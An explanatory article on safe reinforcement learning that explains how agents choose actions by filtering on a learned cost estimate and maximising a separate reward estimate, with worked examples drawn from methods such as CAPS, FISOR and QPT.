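# Choosing actions from separate reward and cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

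## The constrained decision problem and its two estimates

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains programs to act well while keeping some measure of harm within bounds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures unwanted events such as collisions or the use of a scarce resource. An agent can learn to predict both numbers for every available action, but it then needs a rule for choosing an action from those predictions. One such rule, cost-filtered selection, discards every action whose predicted cost is too high and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward.

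### States, actions and the constrained objective

A state describes the situation in which the agent has to act, and an action is one of the things it can do there. For example, in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for research on safe learning, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal. The state consists of the robot's sensor readings, the action drives its motors, and the reward grows as it nears the goal. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, defines the default cost for these environments as 1 on every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 on every other step.

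The agent's policy, π, assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and a trajectory, τ, is the record of what happened in it. The return, R(τ), is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the cumulative cost, C(τ), is the sum of the costs.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version with episodes of fixed length: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function with the probability of each next state, a reward function r, a cost function c that never goes below zero, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Let J_r(π) be the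 average return of a policy π and J_c(π) its average cumulative cost. The task is then to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa .$$

Both averages are taken over all the trajectories the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A person chooses the cost limit κ. A policy is feasible if its average cost is at most κ, and the best feasible policy is the one with the highest average return. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough to show how the selection rule works.

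### Two critics, learned in the same way

The objective scores whole policies, whereas an agent in the middle of an episode has to score single actions. It does so with two functions, which practitioners call critics (the symbol 𝔼 stands for the same kind of average, here over everything that may follow once the agent has taken action a in state s):

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{H} r(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big],\qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{H} c(s_k,a_k)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

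The reward critic, Q_r^π(s,a), estimates the total reward from now to the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s. The cost critic, Q_c^π(s,a), estimates the total cost over the same period. Turning into a narrow aisle may incur no immediate cost and still have a high Q_c^π, because collisions tend to happen further down the aisle. Both estimates also depend on what the agent does after action a. The superscript π denotes the policy the agent is assumed to follow from then on, called its continuation policy.

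Many papers add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward or cost k steps ahead by γ^k. *SGPC* (2026) defines both critics this way. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the reward version and obtains the cost version by replacing r with c. When γ is below 1, Q_c is a discounted total, which matters when it is compared with a limit on the undiscounted total.

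An agent could estimate Q_c by playing many episodes to the end and averaging what each one cost. Most methods use bootstrapping instead, in which the estimate for the next state stands in for the part of the episode still to come. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, pays cost c, lands in state s′ and would there take action a′. The cost critic then moves a small step towards a target made of the cost just paid and its own estimate for what follows:

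$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')-Q_c(s,a)\,\big].$$

The step size α is a small positive number. For example, if γ = 1, α = 0.1, the current estimate for s is 2, the cost of this step is 1 and the estimate for s′ is 3, then the target is 1 + 3 = 4. The gap is 2, so the estimate for s rises by 0.1 × 2, from 2 to 2.2. No state follows the last step of an episode, so the target there is that step's observed cost, which influences the estimates for earlier states over many updates. When a neural network holds the estimates, the update adjusts the network's weights to narrow the same gap. The agent can learn from every step without waiting for the outcome, but an error in the estimate for s′ carries over into the estimate for s.

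The procedure is the same for rewards and costs. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook with code, writes one function for the bootstrapped error and calls it twice, first with the rewards and the reward critic's values, then with the costs and the cost critic's. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly reuse a whole algorithm. Their method, CAPS, is for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. It trains the cost critic by running an ordinary offline algorithm on the cost data, minimizing the total instead of maximizing it. Both critics in CAPS also have a time index because episodes are finite, so the same spot on the floor has less cost ahead of it with two steps left than with two hundred.

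### Why cost stays apart from reward

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed multiple w of the cost from the reward and train an ordinary agent on the difference, which removes the need for a second critic. The designer must then choose w, the amount of reward that makes up for one unit of cost, before training starts.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer wants a tolerable collision rate but can set only the fine, and it is hard to predict what rate a given fine will produce. In the constrained version, she states the acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods call this adjustable fine a multiplier. Ray and colleagues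 state the general problem more formally, writing that there is no invertible map between the desired level of safety and the right trade-off parameter that a designer could check before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything.

Every merged reward contains such a rate, whether or not its designer had one in mind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) exposes this rate in several published driving rewards by estimating the number of kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked earn the same score. The paper also considers a drawback of simply raising the collision penalty. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive, and then get stuck standing still. The same w can therefore discourage collisions in a skilled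 policy and stop an unskilled one from moving.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally. They say a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own because it weighs quantities that may have different units, whereas a limit has the same units as the quantity it limits. In their example, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters at zero. A systematic search over penalties took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can reach it in one run.

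Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to a constrained problem. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If we replace the constraint by adding w·sin x to the objective, the minimum is at π/2 for every w below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every w above 1, which leaves the whole allowance unused. No value of w gives the right answer. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a related problem in constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Even with the optimal weights, maximising the combined reward may not solve the constrained problem, because the best policy may have to choose randomly between actions.

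A separate limit is also easier to change. Chemingui and colleagues mention crop management, where rules on water and nitrogen use vary over time, and spraying drones, which must cover as much of a field as the available battery power allows. If the two critics are separate, the agent uses the limit κ only when comparing actions, so an operator can change it at deployment. A penalty built into the reward would need a new w and another round of training for each new limit.

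Constraints are not the right tool everywhere. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their claim to requirements that are not negotiable, and they accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. A limit fits safety requirements because, as Ray and colleagues point out, there is usually a point past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty still penalizes any cost below it.

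Critics of constrained learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture, without offering an experiment, that cost functions will carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people holds whatever a robot is building. The critics' worry is fair, but it applies equally to a merged reward, which needs the same cost function and also an exchange rate between reward and cost.

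### What "within the limit" can mean

The same limit on cost can be much stricter under one formulation than under another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. Three are easy to confuse, and with a limit of 5 they differ as follows.

The CMDP objective above limits the **average episode cost**. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth averages 5, so it satisfies a limit of 5. The average is also taken over starting states, which can produce odd-looking results. In a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, moving right from the left-hand state incurs a penalty, and starting in the right-hand state earns a credit of the same size. Always moving right is allowed if at most half of the episodes start on the left and forbidden if more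 do, although the act and its consequences are the same in both cases.

**A limit on every episode** requires the cumulative cost to stay at or below 5 with probability 1. The policy that occasionally incurs a cost of 50 violates this limit, while one that incurs a cost of 4 in every episode satisfies it.

**No violation at any state.** The cost of each step must stay within a threshold, which is zero if any positive cost counts as a violation. The policy with a cost of 4 per episode also fails, because it enters a hazard zone or hits something in every run. Wachi and colleagues associate this requirement with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one mistake may be irreversible. Some methods for meeting it replace the cost total with a reachability estimate of whether the agent can still avoid a violation.

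If costs are never negative, a policy with no violations keeps every episode within the limit, and a policy that keeps every episode within the limit also keeps the average within it. The reverse does not hold, as the two policies above show, unless the limit is zero. Non-negative costs can average zero only if every cost is zero, so in that case the three requirements are the same.

An average cost can still be used to bound the probability of any violation. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability that an episode contains at least one cannot exceed the average number per episode, so an average of 0.01 guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this principle. For an episode with time steps 0 to T and a tolerated failure probability δ, an unsafe state costs 1 −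 δ/(T+1) and a safe state costs −δ/(T+1). Without discounting, if the total cost averages zero or less, the probability of failure is at most δ. The paper points out that the two conditions are not equivalent. A policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred, but spends 50 steps in unsafe states when it does, averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. It satisfies a 1 per cent bound on failure, but its average is fifty times the 0.01 that would guarantee that bound.

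*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires agents to satisfy their constraints with probability 1 even during training, while the objective of a CMDP applies only to the final policy. Most of the evidence on the selection rule concerns the weakest requirement, a constraint on average cost, because the common benchmarks measure that average.

### A running example

In a simple one-step example, an agent has three actions, "wait", "slow" and "fast", and a cost limit of 5. It has incurred no cost so far, so its remaining budget, the limit minus the cost already incurred, is also 5. The episode ends after the action, so each critic's value is just the immediate reward or cost, and both critics are exact.

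| Action | Estimated cost, Q_c | Estimated reward, Q_r | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 12 | No |

Cost-filtered selection first removes "fast", whose cost of 10 is over the limit. It then picks "slow", whose reward of 4 is higher than the reward of 2 for "wait". Later sections test whether that is the right choice.

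## What the cost estimate predicts and how the limit is set

In the running example, the episode ended after one action, so the estimated cost had only one possible meaning. In a longer episode, the critic may predict the total cost still to come, the chance of any accident, or how bad the worst moment will be. The prediction also depends on how the agent behaves after the action, and the limit may stay fixed or shrink as the agent incurs cost. Each of these choices can change which actions the filter keeps.

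### Five predictions for one action

Suppose the two cost patterns compared in the previous section now belong to two actions open to a robot. A shortcut costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the tenth, while a detour always costs 4. Every unsafe step costs 1. With some plausible limits, the filter keeps different actions depending on the prediction it uses:

| Prediction | Limit | Shortcut | Detour | Filter keeps |
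|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 5 | 5 | 4 | Both |
| Probability of any violation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | Shortcut |
| Worst future violation | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Neither |
| Peak cost of a single step | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 5 | 50 | 4 | Detour |

The expected total cost is the Q_c of the previous section, with the same update.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add an estimate of the probability of ever failing. Their method, RESPO, defines it for a policy π as

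$$\phi^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_{t}\mathbb{1}\{s_t\ \text{unsafe}\}\Big]=\max\Big\{\mathbb{1}\{s\ \text{unsafe}\},\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\phi^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An unsafe state has a value of 1 because the failure has already happened, while a safe state takes the average value of the states that may follow it. Here and below, fixing the first action turns a value for states into one for actions. In training, RESPO multiplies the next state's learned estimate, p(s′), by γ so that learning converges, and the target becomes max{𝟙{s unsafe}, γp(s′)}. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen 100 steps from now gets an estimate of 0.37, so a limit on p is not a literal probability.

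The worst future violation comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can or cannot avoid. It needs a function h(s) that is positive when state s breaks the safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the largest value of h along the whole trajectory:

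$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_{t}h(s_t)=\max\{h(s),\,V_h^{\pi}(s')\}.$$

In one task, a small quadrotor must keep its height z between 0.5 and 1.5, so h(s) is the larger of 0.5 − z and z − 1.5. At a height of 1.4, h is −0.1 and the quadrotor is currently safe, but V_h is already positive if it is climbing too fast to stop before 1.5. The definition of V_h assumes that only one trajectory can follow from each state. The table extends it to chance events by using the worst possible trajectory, which is why both actions fail.

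Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost of any single step to a chosen value b. With h(s) = c(s) − b, this is the same requirement as keeping the worst violation at or below zero. Their critic handles random outcomes by averaging over the next states before taking the maximum:

$$Q_{\text{peak}}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{peak}}(s')\big]\big\}.$$

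They claim that this matches the true peak constraint only when the environment is deterministic. For example, suppose the present state has zero cost, and the next state has a peak cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the critic estimates 1, which is within a limit of 2, even though one run in ten reaches 10.

The last row of the table is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction β of episodes. For a random total cost C,

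$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At β = 1 it equals the ordinary average. It has no update as simple as the others, because the worst tenth of all episodes need not contain the worst tenth of continuations from each state along the way. A critic can instead learn the spread of possible totals. It stores estimates θ_i for several quantile levels τ_i, such as the totals that 5, 15 or 95 per cent of episodes stay below. After each step it forms a sample total y from the cost just paid plus γ times one of the next state's quantile estimates, and it updates

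$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\alpha\big(\tau_i-\mathbb{1}\{y<\theta_i\}\big).$$

The average of the highest estimates then approximates the CVaR.

### How the reachability update works

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, learn the worst future violation from a fixed dataset. Their method, FISOR, repeatedly applies an update called the feasible Bellman operator:

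$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\},\qquad V_h(s')=\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a').$$

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets h to −1 when the step's cost is zero and to 25 when the cost is positive, as FISOR does. Its method, FOCAL, then keeps the actions with Q_h ≤ 0.

With these values and γ = 0.99, the update gives the following results for exact critics in a deterministic environment:

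- A state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of −1, since 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.
- An unsafe state has a value of 25, whatever follows it.
- A safe state one step before an unavoidable violation has a value of 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74, and a state one step earlier has a value of 24.48.
- A state with one action leading to a violation and another leading to permanent safety has a value of −1, because V_h takes the minimum over actions.

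*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) explains the term (1 − γ)h(s) by noting that the undiscounted equation is not a contraction, which means that repeated updates need not shrink errors. For example, if a safe state with h(s) = −1 always leads back to itself, its undiscounted value x has to satisfy x = max(−1, x). This is true of −1 but also of any larger number, so a wrong estimate of 5 would stay at 5. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the next update gives −0.01 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.94, and further updates bring the estimate down toward −1.

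Zero is the natural threshold because h changes sign where a state becomes unsafe, and the maximum of several numbers is at or below zero only if all of them are. The designer therefore does not have to decide how much cost is acceptable. A cost critic can in principle express the same requirement as Q_c ≤ 0, but costs are never negative, so a perfectly safe action has a true value of zero and any overestimate makes it look unsafe. With the reachability values above, a safe action has a value of −1, so an overestimate of almost 1 would still leave it below zero.

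Zheng and colleagues tested this difference by replacing the reachability critic in FISOR with a cost critic. The reachability version earned more reward on all eight simulated robot tasks. In a task where a small car runs along a track, for example, its normalised reward was 0.73, compared with −0.33 for the cost-critic version. The reachability version also stayed within the cost limit on every task, while the cost-critic version exceeded it on two.

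However, discounting limits how far ahead the zero threshold can detect a violation. If a violation is unavoidable in n steps, the update gives a value of 26γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to n = 324 and then negative, so a state certain to fail in 325 steps is classified as safe. Giving unsafe states a value of 25 instead of 1 makes this horizon much longer. With a value of 1, the formula would be 2γⁿ − 1 and the horizon only 68 steps.

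In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) raise this objection to discounted reachability in general, noting that long horizons shrink the values and the margins between safe and unsafe states. Their alternative starts with the set of states that are safe now. Each round removes the states from which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, so the states left after k rounds are those from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. The training labels are always 0 or 1, however far ahead the danger lies. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) keeps discounting but proposes a contraction operator that preserves the reachability information in the value. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) takes a simpler approach and gives the safety critic its own discount factor, so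 the designer can choose a longer horizon for safety than for reward.

A worst-case value also carries little information about how to limit the damage once a violation is certain. Ganai and colleagues point out that V_h changes only if the worst moment on a trajectory changes, so an agent minimising V_h may accumulate any number of smaller violations. With only the two values −1 and 25, the exact Q_h depends solely on the time until the first violation, so a route with one unsafe step scores the same as a route with fifty if both become unsafe at the same moment. In an experiment with RESPO, replacing the cumulative cost with V_h led to high total costs. This is compatible with the FISOR result because the two experiments test different uses of the critic. FISOR uses it to separate safe states from unsafe ones, which a signed value does well. RESPO has to measure damage in states where some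 violation is likely, and a total is more informative there.

### The policy that acts next

The choice of continuation policy can decide whether an action passes the filter. Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 5 considers entering a narrow aisle. Entering costs nothing. Once inside, it can creep through at a cost of 1 or rush through at a cost of 10, and then the episode ends. The robot's reward-seeking policy always rushes, whereas the drivers who produced the training data crept through 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 1 and exact critics, the estimated cost of entering depends on the continuation policy:

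| Continuation policy | Next-state value used in the update | Estimated cost of entering | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost policy | min over a′ of Q_c(s′,a′) | 1 | Yes |
| Agent's own policy | Q_c(s′,a′), with a′ chosen by the agent's policy | 10 | No |
| Policy behind the data | Q_c(s′,a′), with a′ taken from the data | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 | Yes |

The least-cost critic estimates whether the agent can still be safe after entering. The critic for the agent's own policy estimates whether it will be safe if it keeps behaving as it does now. The critic for the data reflects what happened to other drivers, so it predicts poorly for a robot that drives differently.

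None of the three necessarily describes the agent that runs. If the robot reapplies the cost filter inside the aisle, the filter removes "rush" because its cost of 10 exceeds the limit, and the robot creeps through at a cost of 1. The least-cost estimate is then correct, while using the critic for the unfiltered policy would have kept the robot out of an aisle it could cross within the limit. If the robot doesn't reapply the filter, it rushes, and relying on the least-cost estimate would have allowed an action that leads to a cost of twice the limit.

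Yu and colleagues use the agent's own policy for their reachability critic. They reject the safest continuation because solving for it produces a policy that always takes the safest action and ignores the task. Their concern applies when one policy is trained for both safety and reward. A filter that uses the least-cost critic only to discard actions avoids this problem, because the agent still chooses among the remaining actions by reward.

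The two choices can also lead to the same boundary between safe and unsafe states. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy never breaks the rule, and the largest feasible set contains those from which at least one policy never does. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the same definitions for learning from fixed data. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover the largest feasible set, the feasible set of any policy that satisfies their constraint equals the largest one. They tested this on a simple system with a position and a velocity, and the learned set closely matched the true set computed by a numerical solver. A half-trained policy's feasible set may be much smaller, so its critic is not guaranteed to give the same boundary.

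The least-cost continuation is harder to learn offline, because the minimum over a′ may pick an action that was never tried and has a meaningless estimate. FISOR therefore fits V_h only to logged actions, using an asymmetric squared error that gives weight τ to actions with Q_h below V_h and 1 − τ to those above it. At τ = 0.5, V_h is the average Q_h over the logged actions, which corresponds to continuing with the policy that produced the data. As τ approaches 1, V_h approaches the lowest Q_h among the logged actions.

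FISOR uses τ = 0.9, so its estimate still depends partly on the policy that collected the data. Suppose half the logged actions in a state have a Q_h of −1 and the other half about 25. The fitted value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, so the critic classes the state as infeasible even though half of the recorded drivers stayed safe. About 74 per cent of the logged actions would have to be safe for the value to drop to zero. If unsafe states had a value of 1 instead of 25, the fitted value would be −0.8 and the critic would class the state as feasible. A large value for unsafe states extends the horizon, as shown above, but also makes the critic more likely to class a state as infeasible when its logged actions include both safe and unsafe ones.

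When the policy and the critic learn together, the speed of learning can change which continuation policy the critic's estimate assumes. RESPO is designed to estimate the failure probability of the safest policy, and its convergence proof requires this estimate to be updated more slowly than the policy. Ganai and colleagues found that when the estimate's learning rate was too high, it settled on the risk of the current policy instead. When the rate was too low, the penalty on violations could grow very large before the estimate converged. In both cases the agent became too cautious and earned less reward.

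### A fixed limit or the remaining budget

A filter for total cost can compare Q_c with either the full limit κ in every state or the remaining budget. If κ = 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, an action with an estimated further cost of 4 passes the full limit, even though the expected total is 7. A filter that uses the remaining budget rejects the action because only 2 is left.

A fixed limit is especially risky with a least-cost critic. For example, a robot whose reward estimates favor shortcuts might face 50 optional ones in a corridor, each with a cost of 1, under a limit of 5. It can always skip the remaining shortcuts and finish at no further cost, so the critic estimates a cost of 1 for taking each one. That is always below the limit, so the robot takes them all, for a total cost of 50. If the limit is instead the remaining budget, the robot takes five and skips the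 rest.

The agent needs to know its remaining budget because it should act differently at the same spot in the corridor with 4 units left than with none. Yu and colleagues show how to include this information within reachability by adding the remaining budget η to the state and setting h(s) = −η(s). If the robot starts with a budget of 5 and incurs a cost of 3, h is −2. If it then incurs a cost of 4, it has exceeded the budget by 2 and h is 2. The worst future value of h is therefore positive exactly when the agent will exceed its budget at some point, so the filter can use a threshold of zero again. Under a zero-violation rule, the agent does not need to track its budget, because the remaining budget is always exactly zero as long as the agent has stayed safe.

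Tracking the budget does not keep every episode within the limit, because the cost estimate is still an average. The shortcut in the opening table, for example, still passes with a full budget of 5. However, the remaining budget is stricter than the CMDP constraint in one way. Once a robot has used up its 5 units, it may incur no more cost in that episode, even if its average cost across episodes is far below the limit.

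### Discounted estimates and undiscounted limits

A filter that compares a discounted Q_c with an undiscounted limit can accept actions whose cost comes much later. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 incurred 200 steps later adds only 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 to the estimate. With a limit of 5, the filter accepts an action that leads to this cost, although the actual cost is twice the limit.

The discounted estimate also understates the total when costs are small and frequent. In an episode of 1,000 steps with an average cost of 0.02 per step, the undiscounted total is 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate at the start is about 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, so the episode appears to meet a limit of 10 when it actually exceeds it.

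Papers often use the same symbol for limits on discounted and undiscounted cost. Zheng and colleagues list the discounted and undiscounted constraints side by side with the same limit l. Keswani and colleagues define the standard constraint with a discounted cost and a limit κ, then follow the benchmark in dividing the undiscounted episode cost by κ. Neither method filters actions by a discounted total, so the mismatch does not affect how either one selects actions. It would affect a filter that compared a discounted Q_c directly with the benchmark's limit.

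A designer can try to convert the limit. If costs arrive evenly over H steps, the discounted total is smaller than the real one by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{(1-\gamma)\,H},$$

which is about 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000. The limit of 10 becomes 1, and the estimate of 2 correctly fails. The factor changes during the episode, though, and with 100 steps left it is 0.63. It also breaks down when costs come in bursts. A cost of 50 that arrives after 500 steps contributes 0.33 to the estimate and passes the converted limit of 1, while an immediate cost of 2 with nothing after it fails, although the real limit is 10.

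For episodes of fixed length, it is cleaner to set γ = 1 and give the critic the number of steps left, so that the estimate, the cost already incurred and the limit are all in the same units. This makes learning harder, because without discounting, an error in the estimate for a late state carries back to earlier states without shrinking.

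## The selection rule step by step

Once the agent has a cost estimate and a limit, it follows the same four steps at every decision. Let b be the limit in the current state s, either the full cost limit κ or the remaining budget.

1. Generate a candidate set A of actions to consider.
2. Filter it, keeping the set F of candidates with Q_c(s,a) ≤ b.
3. Take the action in F with the highest Q_r(s,a).
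4. If F is empty, take a fallback action, usually the candidate with the lowest Q_c(s,a).

As a formula, the chosen action is

$$a^{*}(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a\in F}Q_r(s,a) & \text{if } F \text{ is not empty},\\[2pt] \arg\min_{a\in A}Q_c(s,a) & \text{if } F \text{ is empty}.\end{cases}$$

The rule compares costs with a fixed limit but compares rewards only with each other. Adding 100 to every reward estimate therefore doesn't change which action is chosen, but adding 1 to every cost estimate can leave F empty. The filter removes any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit, however high its reward. With a limit of 5, the rule chooses an action with a cost of 5 and a reward of 1 over one with a cost of 5.1 and a reward of 1,000.

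### A full example: CAPS

CAPS, the offline method of Chemingui and colleagues, gets its candidate actions from two or more trained policies. The simplest version uses a reward policy, trained only to maximize reward, and a cost policy, trained only to minimize cost. Each outputs one action for the current state, and these two actions are the candidates. An action passes if its estimated cost plus the cost incurred so far is at most κ, which is the remaining-budget test from the previous section.

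Here is how CAPS would handle three consecutive decisions with κ = 5:

| Step | Cost so far | Proposed by | Q_c | Cost so far + Q_c | Q_r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Reward policy | 4 | 4 | 9 | Taken |
| 1 | 0 | Cost policy | 1 | 1 | 6 | Passes, but has the lower reward |
| 2 | 3 | Reward policy | 3 | 6 | 7 | Removed |
| 2 | 3 | Cost policy | 1 | 4 | 5 | Taken |
| 3 | 6 | Reward policy | 4 | 10 | 4 | Removed |
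| 3 | 6 | Cost policy | 1 | 7 | 2 | Taken as the fallback |

Both actions pass at step 1, so the agent takes the one with the higher reward estimate and incurs a cost of 3. At step 2, the reward policy's action would bring the expected total to 6, which is over the limit, so only the cost policy's action passes. Its cost estimate of 1 is an average over two outcomes. With probability 3/4 the action leads to no further cost, and with probability 1/4 it incurs a cost of 3 immediately and 1 later. The second outcome occurs here, so the agent has exceeded the limit by step 3. No action can pass now, so the agent takes the one with the lowest Q_c to limit further cost.

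Costs are never negative, so an agent that exceeds its budget cannot get back under it. If the critics are exact, it then uses the fallback for the rest of the episode and ignores reward.

The cost critic in CAPS comes from training the cost policy, so it estimates the future cost of taking an action and then following that policy. If an action passes the cost filter, the cost policy can therefore still finish within the limit on average. Chemingui and colleagues turn this into a bound on expected cost. The reward critic comes from training the reward policy, so it estimates the future reward of taking an action and then following the reward policy with no filter. The two estimates describe different futures for the same action, and usually neither happens, so Chemingui and colleagues call the reward step heuristic.

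An implementer has to decide where to count the current step's cost. The selection formula of Chemingui and colleagues adds the cost up to and including the current step, while their guarantee uses only the cost before it. If Q_c also includes the current step, the selection formula counts that step's cost twice. For example, if the current cost is 1, an action that would bring the total to exactly 5 appears to bring it to 6, and the filter removes it.

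Extra policies require little computation because they need no critics of their own. CAPS runs a complete offline algorithm twice, once for each critic, and then extracts each intermediate policy from the combination Q_r − λ_kQ_c, using a different weight λ_k. One version imitates the logged actions and multiplies each action's influence on training by exp(β(A_r − λ_kA_c)). Here β is a positive constant, and the advantages A_r and A_c measure how far the action's reward and cost estimates exceed their normal values in that state. For example, with β = 1, A_r = 2 and A_c = 1, the multiplier is 7.4 for λ_k = 0, 2.7 for λ_k = 1 and 0.37 for λ_k = 3. The weights λ_k determine which actions the policies suggest, but the choice between those suggestions still depends on the limit.

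All the policies share most of one neural network and differ only in their final layers. Sharing makes the cost policy earn more reward but also incur more cost. In a simulated task where a car drives to a series of goals, a separately trained cost policy had a normalised reward of about −0.1 and almost no cost, while the shared version had a reward of about 0.33 and an episode cost of about 20. Chemingui and colleagues count this as a benefit because the cost policy now suggests more useful actions. However, the cost policy also supplies the fallback, so the fallback becomes less safe.

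### Where the candidates come from

An agent with a short list of actions, such as keeping its lane, moving left or moving right, can score all of them, so it cannot miss one that passes. Scoring every action is impossible with continuous controls. Even with only ten settings per motor, a robot with eight motors has 100 million combinations, so it needs a generator that suggests a manageable number of reasonable actions.

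CAPS generates candidates by training policies with different priorities. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces QPT, which generates them by giving a single policy different targets. The policy is a transformer, a neural network that predicts how a sequence continues. It takes the last ten steps and two targets, the reward still to be collected and the cost still allowed, and outputs an action that fits them. By default, QPT generates 50 actions at each decision. It adds random noise to the reward target and leaves the cost target unchanged, so the candidates correspond to higher and lower reward targets under the same cost allowance. A graphics processor computes all 50 in one batch.

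Some of these requests are impossible because no recorded episode has such a high reward at such a low cost. QPT prepares the transformer for them by adding relabelled episodes to the training data. Suppose the targets are a reward of 100 and a cost of 5, but the best recorded episode within that cost has a reward of 60 and a cost of 4. QPT copies this episode and raises its reward targets by 40 and its cost targets by 1 throughout. This trains the transformer to produce the best behaviour within the cost target when the requested reward is out of reach.

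In QPT, a candidate passes if Q_c(s,a) is at most the current cost target. QPT subtracts each cost from the target as the agent incurs it, so a target that starts at κ is again the remaining budget. Unlike the cost critic in CAPS, QPT's critic includes a discount factor γ and assumes that the transformer policy acts next. If γ is below 1, QPT compares a discounted estimate with an undiscounted budget, the mismatch described at the end of the previous section.

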